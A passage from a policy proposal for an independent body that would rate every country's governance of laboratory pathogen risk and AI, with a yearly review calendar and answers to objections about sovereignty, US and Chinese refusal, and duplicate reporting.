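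A rating could come first and make certification easier later. The published minimums for AI, such as legal power to suspend a dangerous system, could serve as a first draft of the certificate's requirements. Countries would have several years to see whether the evidence was reliable before any trade depended on it.

| Body | Can it judge countries? |
|---|---|
| WHO | It publishes governments' own scores, and outside experts score a country only by invitation |
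| IHR committee | No, it advises and assists |
| ICAO | Yes, but only on aviation |
| Biological Weapons Convention support unit | No |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | No |
| OECD | Yes, for members that follow its AI recommendation, without ranking them |
| Network of AI safety institutes | No, its members test models |

### A workable arrangement

No existing body has a mandate to rate all countries on both risks, and waiting for one could take a decade. The most practical start would be a non-governmental publisher with an independent board, which could rate every country from public sources without anyone's permission. A group of willing governments could then invite the publisher to carry out in-depth reviews. The Independent Panel recommends a similar route for assessing pandemic risk, in which a small, geographically diverse coalition tests an approach that formal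 institutions can adopt later.

The board should include people from every region. Funding should be fixed for at least five years, with no donor paying more than about a fifth of the total. If the United Nations later gives the body a mandate, the board should keep the final say over scores.

The yearly calendar could look like this:

| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| 31 October | The evidence period closes |
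| November to January | Researchers update about 20 indicators for every country and check three randomly chosen answers from each |
| February to mid-March | Governments see their drafts and have six weeks to reply |
| Mid-March to April | A panel settles disputes and records the reason for each change |
| Early May | The body publishes every country's page, shortly before the World Health Assembly |
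| June to September | Governments publish action plans, and the body checks overdue fixes and tests AI incident channels without warning |
| All year | Teams carry out in-depth reviews in rotation |

The right of reply should let a government correct facts but not delay publication. If a government disagrees with a judgement, the body can print the government's answer beside the score. If the government doesn't reply, the body should note that on the page.

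In-depth reviews would have to be less frequent for most countries. Suppose the body visited the 30 countries with the most dangerous laboratories or the most advanced AI every three years, and the other 165 every eight. It would carry out about 31 reviews a year, about 50% more than the 21 Joint External Evaluations that WHO supported in 2024. To reduce the work, the body could use recent WHO evaluations where they exist and visit those countries only to check laboratory security and AI oversight. It should also visit a country early if the country has a serious incident or its documents don't support its answers.

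A May publication date suits health better than AI, because a government can repeal an important AI law in June. The body should put a dated notice on the country's page within days of such a change, but leave the score unchanged until the next edition. If it updated scores between editions, they would come from different dates and readers couldn't compare them.

### Sovereignty, refusal and duplicate reporting

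Some governments will see a rating as interference. According to Fletcher, Italy told the UN meeting in September 2026 that recent agreements gave WHO a role beyond its constitution and infringed national sovereignty. But a rating doesn't force a country to do anything, and researchers have always been free to read a country's published laws. In-depth reviews would happen only by invitation.

But this reply doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the rating is meant to put pressure on governments. The better argument is that laboratory leaks and AI failures can harm people in other countries, who have a fair claim to know how well a government controls these risks. That argument applies much more strongly to pathogen security than to hospital beds, so the body should be most insistent about the indicators where other countries bear the risk.

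The United States and China could both refuse to take part. The United States left WHO in January 2026, opposed the pandemic declaration, and voted against the appointment of the UN's AI panel in February. China's government publishes much less about its security arrangements than most democracies do. But both countries lend experts to ICAO's audits, so neither objects to every form of international review. They seem more willing to accept review when the subject is technical and their own industries benefit.

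If either of the two leading AI countries refused access, the body could still score its laws, public test results and enforcement record, but it couldn't check how well developers protect their models from theft or whether a testing institute can really stop a release. Those marks should read "access refused" instead of "no", and the country shouldn't be able to get the top grade. This would penalize refusal, though probably only slightly for a superpower. A rating with weak evidence on these two countries would be much less useful, but it could still cover most of the world's laboratories and nearly all the governments that rely on other countries' AI.

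Duplicate reporting is the most credible objection and the easiest to fix. Officials already fill in WHO's self-assessment, declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention and forms for donors. One field expert told the Independent Panel that countries see monitoring as extra work that doesn't help them make choices.

The rating body should therefore fill in each country's page from existing reports and ask the government only to correct it. If it needs a new fact, it should first ask WHO or the OECD to add a question to a form that officials already complete, and it should drop an old question for every new one. Regional bodies could share their country visits with the rating body, so that one team could serve both reviews in one week. A small health ministry would then spend a few days a year on the rating, mostly checking facts it had already sent to other organizations.
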